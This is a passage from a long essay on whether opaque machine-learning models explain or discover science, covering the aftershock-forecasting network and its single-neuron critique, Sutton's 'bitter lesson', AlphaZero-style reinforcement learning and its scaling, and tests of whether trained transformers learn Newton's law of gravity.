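Sullivan could answer that by "link" she means a connection between the causes or dependencies that a model uncovers and those in the world, so evidence for a correlation would not be enough. But it is hard to see how anyone could test whether a network has found a real cause without knowing which cause it is supposed to have found. Learning this about an opaque network requires studying it, if only from outside. On this stricter reading of "link", reducing link uncertainty requires some understanding of the model.

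Scientists sometimes know that a network contains an explanation. Beisbart discusses a network that learned from the orbits of the planets and turned out to compute Newton's gravitational forces. He calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because the network's makers had designed the connections between its nodes to represent forces and had built in Newton's second and third laws.

He accepts that scientists can also learn about causes by running a model several times. In his climate science example, researchers trained a random forest, a different kind of machine-learning model, on monthly temperatures and on "forcing", which is roughly the change in the net energy flowing into the atmosphere. The model reproduced the observed warming when they included the forcing caused by humans, but not when they left it out. This suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause, and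 the researchers did not need to know how the model worked inside to learn this.

The inference is sound only if the model correctly represents the relationship between forcing and temperature, and if no other cause changes along with the one the researchers vary. The researchers must already know a good deal about the climate to be confident of both conditions. Even then, they have identified one cause but not the laws or mechanism through which it warms the planet. Beisbart counts this as a contribution to understanding, though a smaller one than a theory provides.

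Much of Sullivan's argument still holds after these replies. People can ignore most of the steps in a model's computation, and even a completely transparent model explains no real phenomenon without outside evidence. But she goes too far when she says that people don't need better insight into a model to understand the phenomenon better, because they have to know what a network relies on to say what it explains.

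### Opaque models as guides to discovery

The philosopher Eamon Duede defends opaque models differently, without requiring them to explain anything. He relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists look for promising ideas, and the context of justification, in which they give reasons for accepting one. Duede agrees that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's output as a finding, as when a doctor acts on its diagnosis. But scientists can also use the output to decide what to investigate.

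In the process he describes, researchers who suspect that two things are related collect data on both and train a network to predict one from the other. If it succeeds, they have a reason to think a relationship exists. They study the network's behaviour to form and refine a hypothesis about the relationship, then justify the hypothesis by some other means. In one of his examples, mathematicians used a network to arrive at a conjecture about knots and then proved a refined version of it, and their proof is valid whether or not anyone understands the network.

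Beisbart does not dispute this, since he considers the usefulness of networks in discovery uncontroversial. Duede's argument is convincing about whether the final result is justified, but it does little to address how good a network's suggestions are. A network that relies on accidental correlations could lead researchers to waste years on its suggestions, even if they never accepted a false theory.

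### The aftershock network

Duede's other example is about earthquakes. A large earthquake changes the stress in the rock around it and sets off aftershocks. Seismologists have good empirical rules for the largest size of aftershocks and for how quickly they die away, but find it harder to forecast where they will occur. A widely used criterion is the change in Coulomb failure stress:

ΔCFS = Δτ + μΔσ

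Here Δτ is the change in the stress that pushes the two sides of a nearby fault past each other, Δσ is the change in the stress that pulls them apart, and μ is a coefficient of friction. If ΔCFS is positive, the earthquake has brought the fault closer to slipping. To calculate it, seismologists have to assume which way the fault runs.

In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes* (2018), DeVries, Viégas and colleagues trained a network that does not need this assumption. They divided the rock around 118 large earthquakes into 5-kilometre cubes and recorded which cubes had aftershocks within a year. For each cube, they calculated the six independent components of the change in stress, then gave the network the absolute values of these components and the negatives of those values. The network had six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 13,451 parameters in total. It output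 the probability that the cube would have an aftershock.

They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that a forecast ranks a random cube with aftershocks above a random cube without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. On earthquakes outside the training set, the network scored 0.849 and the Coulomb criterion 0.583. Neither would be much use as a warning, since only 6% of the cubes the network flagged had aftershocks, and only 3% of those the Coulomb criterion flagged. Aftershocks are rare at this scale, and fewer than 2% of the cubes in the training data had any.

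The researchers then compared the network's forecast for an idealised fault with 40 simpler quantities. Three of them each accounted for more than 98% of the variance in the forecast: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises yield criterion (a combined measure of the stresses that distort a material) and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. PreventionWeb quotes Brendan Meade, one of the researchers, as saying that the network "came up with something that was highly interpretable". A conference abstract from the group, *Deep learning for aftershock location patterns and the earthquake cycle* (DeVries, Thompson and colleagues, 2018), presents the network as a counterexample to the common claim that deep learning produces black boxes.

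The simple quantities also forecast aftershocks about as well as the network did. The maximum shear stress and the von Mises criterion each scored about 0.847 on its own. When DeVries and colleagues left out the deepest cubes, both scored 0.838 and a retrained network scored 0.833. But the network scored higher in 18 of 20 further tests, which used only one reconstruction of each earthquake.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with a single neuron:

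P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x)])

P is the probability of an aftershock in a cube, x is one of the three stress quantities, and β₀ and β₁ are the only parameters. This two-parameter model scored 0.85, the same as the network with 13,451 parameters, and the two were equally precise. Mignan and Broccardo also point out that Meade, DeVries and their co-authors had already obtained about 0.85 in 2017 with the same stress quantities. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, printed the criticism under the title *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction* (2019).

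Mignan and Broccardo then left stress out altogether. They used only the distance r from the cube to the part of the fault that had broken, and the average distance d that the two sides had slipped, both in metres:

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d)])

This model has three parameters and scored 0.86. The odds of an aftershock, P / (1 − P), are very nearly proportional to √d / r, where d is the slip and r is the distance. Doubling the distance roughly halves the odds, and quadrupling the slip roughly doubles them. For an earthquake with one metre of slip, the formula gives odds of about 2.5 to 1 at 10 kilometres and 1.2 to 1 at 20 kilometres. These odds are far too high for real cubes, because the training set was balanced between cubes with and without aftershocks, but a person can use the rule to compare places without a computer.

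Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, notes that seismologists already knew aftershocks become rarer with distance. The data scientist Rajiv Shah also suspected that the original test was flawed. *aftershocks issues*, the notes to his re-analysis, reports similar results from 1,500 rows of data instead of the original paper's 4.7 million. He was puzzled that the network scored higher on the test data than on the training data, and suggested that information might have leaked from one set to the other. Synced (2019) reports that DeVries and Meade rejected his concerns as scientifically unfounded and said they had achieved their aim of gaining insight into aftershock patterns. Still, the similar results from so little data fit Mignan and Broccardo's finding that the pattern is simple.

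The case supports Duede less than he suggests. He says that the network led researchers to three quantities that geophysicists had not considered relevant. But the group had tested these quantities the year before, and DeVries and colleagues say that earlier aftershock studies had used some of them successfully. The network provided some evidence that the simple quantities capture nearly everything in the stress data that helps to forecast aftershocks, since it is much more flexible and found little more. That is useful, but a smaller contribution than discovering the quantities. Duede's general point still holds, because researchers can test a stress quantity against earthquake records without relying on the network.

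Beisbart would say that nobody has shown that the network contains an explanation. DeVries and colleagues compared its outputs with known formulas but did not examine its internal activity. The outputs closely match the maximum shear stress, but that doesn't show that the network calculates shear stress. Even if it does, shear stress may not cause the aftershocks. Stress changes are usually largest near the broken fault, so a network that receives only stresses may be using them as a measure of distance.

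The network and the single neuron also allow a comparison that Sullivan's three examples don't, because they forecast the same aftershocks about equally well and only the network is opaque. Replacing the network with the neuron did not explain why aftershocks occur where they do, which supports her view that removing opacity is not enough. But with the simpler models, people had a rule they could reason with and could see that the network's success was weak evidence for any particular account of stress. Sullivan would call this "link uncertainty", and people recognised how large it was by finding a simple description of what the network did.

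The formula with distance and slip doesn't explain aftershocks either, and it may not count against the Coulomb theory. Mignan suggests that the theory would predict a similar pattern around the fault if seismologists assumed that the main earthquake released all the regional stress. He expects the Coulomb criterion would then also score about 0.85, but calls this speculation because nobody has redone the full analysis.

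## The case that scaled reinforcement learning will produce progress without understanding

The philosophers who argue about opaque models all want explanations and differ over where to find them, whereas some researchers in reinforcement learning (RL) want machines that make discoveries. These researchers think that more computing power and practice help a machine more than people's existing knowledge does. If they are right about science too, laboratories that stop to work out what their models have learned will fall behind those that keep scaling.

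### The bitter lesson

The best-known statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short blog post by Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin, because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. During a single project, the available computing power hardly changes, so the quickest way to improve a program is to put more human knowledge into it. A few years later, far more computing power is available, and the hand-built knowledge often makes the extra power harder to use.

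Sutton describes the pattern in four steps. Researchers build what they know into a program. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back. The breakthrough comes from rivals who scale up learning or search (trying out very many possibilities).

The chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years on the game's special structure. Sutton says the same thing happened in go twenty years later. In a speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, deep networks have replaced early programs that looked for edges and cylinders.

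All these contests have a score. A program wins or loses the game, and transcribes a word correctly or doesn't. Nobody asked whether the winning program explained anything about chess or speech, so the cases show only that building in understanding is a poor way to improve performance. To apply the lesson to science, one must also assume that a machine can search for scientific progress and that a score can measure it.

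Sutton thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, so he advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to describe space, objects or symmetries, and to build only methods that let a machine find such things out for itself. He wants agents that can make discoveries as people do, without starting from human discoveries.

### The era of experience

Six years later, Sutton wrote a sequel, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the go program AlphaGo. By then, large language models had become the dominant kind of AI. These models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and then from human raters' judgments of their answers. Silver and Sutton argue that this approach will reach a limit in mathematics, coding and science for two reasons. Developers have used up most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model, or soon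 will. And new theorems and scientific breakthroughs are by definition missing from what people have already written.

They give no figures for the shortage. Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would exhaust the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers could still make better use of the same text, but the estimate supports the claim that the supply of text cannot keep growing with the machines.

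The supply of experience can keep growing because the agent produces it by acting. Silver and Sutton add that the data must improve as the agent does, since a strong agent soon becomes too good for any fixed method of generating examples. Self-play meets this requirement because the opponent improves at the same rate as the agent.

Advocates of scaled reinforcement learning also want to change who decides what counts as success. If an expert judges a scientific agent's proposed experiment before anyone runs it, the agent cannot learn a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it turned out to be a key to winning. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) points out that human raters might have given such a move a thumbs-down.

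Silver and Sutton instead propose "grounded" rewards, signals that come from the environment. An agent looking for a stronger material might be rewarded based on the tensile strength that a materials simulator computes, and one trying to reduce global warming based on measured carbon dioxide. A user could state a broad goal, and a separate network could choose and combine the signals to match it, with corrections from the user over time.

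Finally, they expect agents to learn over months or years in one continuous stream and to reason in ways unlike human thought. An agent trained to imitate the reasoning of 5,000 years ago, they write, might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People got beyond such explanations by testing ideas against the world, so a machine that only imitates people will inherit their errors. This is a good argument for experiments but less clearly one against human knowledge, since each generation of physicists began by learning what the last one knew.

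### Is understanding unnecessary, or only late?

Enthusiasm for scaling rests on two claims. The strong claim is that science can progress without anyone understanding the results. The weak claim is that capability comes first and understanding follows from it.

Noah Smith makes the strong claim about fields that may have no short laws, and Vinay Prasad makes a similar one about medicine. Sutton comes close to it in *The Bitter Lesson*, but only about how to build AI. He objects to building human discoveries into AI partly because doing so makes it harder to see how discovery works, so he does want to understand the learning process.

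Silver and Sutton's joint essay is closer to the weak claim. They expect agents to discover new principles and refine their own understanding by experiment. They cite an earlier hypothesis, "reward is enough", that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal in a complex environment may require many skills. On this reasoning, an agent rewarded for finding stronger materials might develop something like a theory of chemical bonds because the theory would help it get more reward. But the theory would be in the machine, and Silver and Sutton list among the risks that AI systems may become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking.

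The history of electricity is the usual precedent for human understanding catching up later. Poggio and Gabrieli (2026) place today's AI somewhere between Volta in 1800 and Maxwell in 1864, when engineers could build useful devices but had no theory of them. They think progress by intuition and brute force is probably unsustainable, so they do not conclude that theory can wait. The precedent also supports the weak claim less than it seems to, because physicists needed 64 years of work to reach the theory even after Volta's battery gave them a steady current to experiment with.

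### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that is betting on RL. Kahn, citing a person familiar with Silver's thinking, reports that Silver wants to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as the largest seed investment ever in Europe.

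The fullest descriptions of the plan come from the company's investors. Sequoia Capital co-led the funding round. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia partners Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin describe a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. It would learn "in a world built to teach it", without first training on human text and without imitating people. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund that has also invested, says the company wants agents that discover new knowledge for themselves and advance science and technology.

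*AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Silver's company chose Google Cloud in June to supply its computing power. By September the company had hired six senior people whom it calls cofounders. Three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players of the video game StarCraft II, and another had helped build Google's MetNet weather models. So far the public record covers the company's ambition, money and staff, but includes no scientific result to assess.

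Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and both are much less keen on artificial worlds. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they think the real world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". Silver and Sutton agreed in 2025 that agents should learn from experience, but they now seem to disagree about how much of it a simulator can supply.

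### How the training works

An RL agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In deep RL the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows its policy.

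Suppose an agent chooses between two chemical recipes and receives a reward of 1 if the product is strong enough and 0 otherwise. Recipe A works 20% of the time and recipe B 60%. If the agent picks A with probability p, its expected reward J(θ) is 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p), or 0.6 − 0.4p, which is highest when p is 0. The agent doesn't know the success rates, so it tries both recipes and shifts towards the one that succeeds more often. J(θ) includes no reward for finding out why B works, so the agent will learn the reason only if knowing it helps it get more reward.

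DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and go, shows how an agent can improve without an outside teacher. Its network takes a position *s* and outputs a probability p(a) for each legal move *a* and a value *v* between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. Training is a loop of search, play and correction.

**Search.** Before each move, the program explores possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

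Q(s, a) + c · p(a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move there, and c is a constant. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well. The other term favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search tries them more. When the search reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program uses that estimate to update the averages along the path. After 800 explorations, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability, π(a). The new probabilities are usually better than the network's original ones because the search takes account of what happens next.

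**Self-play.** The program plays both sides, picking each move according to π, until the game ends. The rules determine the result *z*: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, from the point of view of the player to move.

**Network update.** An optimiser adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term is small when the network predicted the result well. The sum is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the last term discourages very large parameters.

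Suppose a position has two legal moves and comes from a game that the player goes on to win. The network gave each move a probability of 0.5 and predicted a value of 0.2, but the search made 720 of its 800 visits to the first move, so π is 0.9 for that move and 0.1 for the other. The squared term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the cross-entropy term is 0.69. If training later moves the network's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 and its value to 0.5, these terms fall to 0.25 and 0.36. The next search then starts from better estimates and searches deeper with the same number of visits.

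The network is trained on the search's output, and the trained network then improves the search. The results of real games, computed from the rules, keep the two from converging on the same errors.

### From go to mathematics

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, gave the bitter lesson its clearest support. It received the rules of go but no human games. According to Znews' *AI làm chao đảo bàn cờ vây*, it began with random moves, and after about three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. After 40 days it had surpassed every earlier version. AlphaZero later overtook the best existing chess programs in four hours, though DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips at once to generate its training games.

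Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also trained the same kind of network on the games of human experts. The human-trained network was better at predicting experts' moves and was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. This comparison is more persuasive than Sutton's historical examples because the researchers held the architecture fixed and changed only the source of the data.

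DeepMind then turned mathematical and engineering problems into games. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, or tables of numbers, takes eight multiplications by the school method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, and applying his method twice multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 instead of 64. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, which searched for methods that use even fewer multiplications. The game starts from a three-dimensional array of numbers that represents the multiplication task. Each move subtracts a simple array that represents one multiplication, and lowers the score by one point. If every entry reaches zero, the moves give a correct algorithm.

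AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices using 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For 5 × 5 matrices in the same arithmetic, it reduced the count from 98 to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced this to 95 by starting from AlphaTensor's solution. They could build on the result because it was an explicit list of steps, even though the network that found it remained opaque.

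A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and researchers hope to use tokamaks for fusion power. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a network in a physics simulator and then ran it on a real tokamak in Lausanne without further training. The network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. The work advanced plasma control without adding to plasma theory.

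AlphaProof applied a version of AlphaZero's method to proofs written in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton report that it started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof system. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored at the level of a silver medal. But people had first translated the problems into Lean, and the programs took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

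These results have since been surpassed. In July 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit, working in ordinary mathematical prose. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that OpenAI issued hundreds of research manuscripts in October 2026, many with proofs in Lean, and warned that the rest could contain errors. Whether such proofs amount to understanding is a separate dispute. The proofs are mixed evidence for learning from experience alone, because these language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing before RL begins.

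AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is often listed with reinforcement learning systems, but it is an evolutionary search. A language model proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions return to the pool to be changed again. The scores affect the pool of programs but not the language model's parameters, so this is not reinforcement learning in the strict sense. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about three-quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. One improvement was a method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, which, like Strassen's method, can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

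Two of the best-known successes of AI in science, AlphaFold 2 and the neural networks that forecast weather, are not evidence for the power of RL. Both learned by supervised training from records that scientists had collected over decades, so they belong to the era of human data.

### How performance grows with computation

Silver and Sutton describe AlphaZero's scalability as potentially unlimited, and earlier measurements on board games are encouraging. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and Pentago and found that playing strength rose as a power law in computation, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplied playing strength by about the same factor.

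The most thorough measurements on language models give a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on RL experiments, mainly with mathematical problems that have checkable answers. They fitted the success rate R on held-out problems with

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

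C is the amount of computation, R₀ is the success rate before RL, and A is the ceiling on that rate. M is the computation that yields half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model achieves half the possible gain when C equals M and 91% of it when C is ten times M. Another tenfold increase adds only 8 percentage points, bringing the total to 99%.

The team used the curve to predict, from the early part of a run, how the model would do at 100,000 processor-hours, and the prediction was accurate. They also found that training recipes differ in the best performance they can reach, and that some that look better with little computation end up worse with a lot. This agrees with Sutton's warning about short-term gains. But it means that more computation will not make up for a poor recipe, so someone has to find a better one or use a larger model.

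Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, is more pessimistic about the cost. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he compared charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. He estimated that developers needed about 10,000 times more RL computation to match the improvement from letting a model work 100 times longer on each answer. Developers could afford such increases while RL was a small part of the training bill. Once RL costs as much as the initial training on text, every further tenfold increase is very expensive. The exact ratio is uncertain because Ord read the values off a few charts for one family of models.

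Researchers also disagree about whether RL gives language models new abilities. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that RL-trained models solved more problems than the original models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given hundreds. This suggests that RL had mostly made existing solutions more likely. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained for much longer on more varied tasks and found some problems that only the RL-trained model could solve. The disagreement matters to Silver and Sutton's case because they need RL to get beyond what the human text already contained. AlphaGo Zero got beyond human knowledge of go, but it didn't start from human text.

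### The engineers' contribution

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that the celebrated learning systems still depended on a great deal of human ingenuity. For instance, people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared in an image. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Even the 1997 chess program is a mixed example. According to Znews, its programmers filled it with all the expertise they could gather from chess masters, and its search used that expertise to judge positions.

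AlphaGo Zero gives a rough estimate of how much design matters. When DeepMind's researchers replaced an ordinary convolutional network with a residual one, in which signals can skip layers, the program gained more than 600 Elo points. On the Elo rating scale, a 600-point lead means winning about 97% of games. Combining the move and value networks into one added roughly another 600 points. The researchers also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a go board doesn't change the meaning of the position.

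AlphaTensor's developers used algebra to help it learn. Breaking an array into simple pieces is hard but adding simple pieces up is easy, so they made practice problems with known solutions by starting from the pieces. AlphaProof began with a language model trained on text, and a second network translated about a million human-written problems into Lean for it to practise on.

Sutton can reply that much of this is knowledge about learning, which he wants people to build in. The reply is fair for residual networks, which work for photographs and speech as well as for go, and it fits AlphaZero's later decision to stop using rotations and reflections. It works less well for AlphaFold 2. Its designers built in facts about geometry, and they gave the network related protein sequences from many species because biologists knew that parts of a protein that touch tend to evolve together. The knowledge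 that helps most may become more general as computing power grows, but so far the record contains no example from the natural sciences in which it became unnecessary.

### A cheap world and a clear reward

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, or about 19 a second. A laboratory running one experiment a day would need more than 13,000 years to run that many. Silver and Sutton concede that physical experience takes time, giving drug trials as an example, and suggest that this could act as a natural brake on AI.

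Speed is useful only if the answers are right. The rules of go determine who has won, a few lines of arithmetic show whether a matrix algorithm is correct, and Lean accepts or rejects a proof. For AlphaEvolve, someone has to write a program that scores the candidates. In all these cases, people could specify exactly what to reward before they knew how to achieve it.

The tokamak simulator was approximate, and its users had to know where it failed. Degrave and colleagues varied the physical quantities they were unsure of during training, so that the network would work across a range of values, and penalised it for entering conditions that the simulator modelled badly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier generation of RL agents did not progress from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect grounded rewards and continuous experience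 to make this possible, but the successes they list from that earlier period are mostly games.

These systems depend on rules that people already understood, which limits what they show about progress without understanding. People invented the rules of go and the logic of Lean, and physicists worked out the equations in the plasma simulator. The systems found long sequences of moves that nobody had known would succeed, but people already understood what each move would do. A physicist in 1900 could not have trained an agent in a simulator of the atom, because writing the simulator would have required quantum mechanics.

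## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the underlying law?

Suppose a planet moves in a circle around a star, and an astronomer wants to know how the star's pull changes with distance. On a circular orbit of radius r, the pull on each unit of the planet's mass must equal v²/r, where v is the planet's speed. One trip around the star takes a time T = 2πr/v, called the period. The astronomer is considering two possible laws, with all constants set to 1:

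If the pull is 1/r², then v = 1/√r and T = 2πr√r.

If the pull is r, then v = r and T = 2π.

At radius 1, both laws give a speed of 1 and a period of 2π, so no amount of data from circular orbits of that radius can distinguish them. A network could predict a million such orbits perfectly without having learned either law. At radius 4, the period is 8 × 2π (about 50) under the 1/r² law and 2π (about 6.3) under the other.

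A network trained only on data at radius 1 will still give an output for radius 4. That output depends on the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit its data equally well. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the bias of a common kind of network, whose neurons turn negative values into zero. The function it computes is made of straight pieces. If such a network learns the periods of orbits between radius 1 and radius 4 under the 1/r² law, it can follow the curve closely in that range, but beyond the data it eventually continues in a straight line. Extending the slope at radius 4 out to radius 16 gives a period of 44 × 2π, while the correct value is 64 × 2π.

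Going from the training radii to radius 16 is a distribution shift, so tests on more orbits with radii between 1 and 4 would not reveal the error. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) makes the same point about networks that predict motion under different strengths of gravity. A low error at the training strengths puts no limit on the error at a new strength unless one assumes something about how gravity enters the motion. For a ball in free flight, each step has a part that doesn't depend on gravity and a part proportional to it, so data from two different strengths are enough in principle to determine both parts.

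More varied data would also help the astronomer. In a slightly elliptical orbit, the star is at one focus under the 1/r² law and at the centre under the other law. Observations of many ellipses therefore contain enough information to identify the law, but a network that predicts them well may not have learned it.

### Planets without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each had a star and up to ten planets that obeyed Newton's laws, except that the planets did not pull on one another. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, the units that language models use for pieces of text. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position.

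The forecasts were excellent. On solar systems outside the training set, R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation in the data. The average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than the error from assuming that the planet stayed where it was.

Vafa and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows Newton's laws can solve a new problem about planets from very little data, so a network that has learned those laws should too. They tested this by fine-tuning, which means training a trained network a little further on a small new dataset. They made 100 such datasets, each with a different quantity that was a simple function of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. The copies tended to give similar answers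 for orbits in very different physical states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they used 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples, including these two:

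F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance. When the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the search didn't cause the failure.

The fine-tuned network probably followed no simple law of force, so it would be too generous to say that it had learned five laws of gravity. Symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, even if they follow no law. The first formula above can vary by less than a factor of two, while distance alone changes the true force by a factor of nearly 20,000 between the smallest and largest simulated orbits.

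The Transmitter concludes that a model like this could never send a rocket to the moon. That seems right for this network, which had learned only planetary orbits and could not infer forces from a few examples. But its failure doesn't show that no network could learn gravity from the same data.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason for the failure by studying networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The networks chose legal moves almost every time. But when the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong. The incorrect board still frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. A network that only has to predict the next move can ignore differences between boards that allow the same moves. Similarly, a network can often predict a planet's next position by extending its path so far, without computing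 a force.

The Othello networks had still learned something useful about the board. The transformer trained earlier on moves was right 96% of the time on a new task, saying whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75% for a transformer without that training. In a simpler game, where a counter moved along a line, the networks did well when the line had a few positions and worse as the researchers added more.

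### Whether fine-tuning is a fair test

Fine-tuning changes the network that it is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this can destroy knowledge the network had. They repeated the planetary experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to it:

estimated force = Wh + b

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, and W and b are numbers fitted to known forces. The probe can only add up activations with fixed weights, so for its estimates to be accurate, the network must already have done most of the calculation. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network's estimates. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had done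 part of the calculation.

Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had weakened the deeper layers' traces of the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but not those of mass. They blame the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. A network can do well on such narrow data by taking shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

Fine-tuning can also make a network's earlier training look more successful than it was. Internò and colleagues studied several networks that predicted simulated supernova explosions badly. Using linear probes, they found almost no trace of the gas's energy in any of the networks, with correlations no higher than about 0.2. After fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.71 because the network learned the task from the new examples.

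These results weaken Vafa's conclusion but don't overturn it. The star's fixed mass can explain the failure on our own solar system, but Vafa and colleagues say their larger test used stars of many different masses. The probe also recovered gravity only roughly, with an average error of about 25%. The formula that fitted it best was 1/r² plus a leftover term that depended on distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

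A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the force to predict anything. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that many quantities may be readable from a network's activations, and a probe doesn't show which of them the network uses. An engineer who wants to apply a network to a new problem learns more from fine-tuning, because it shows how well the network adapts. Someone who hopes to extract a law has more reason to use a probe.

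### From ellipses to forces

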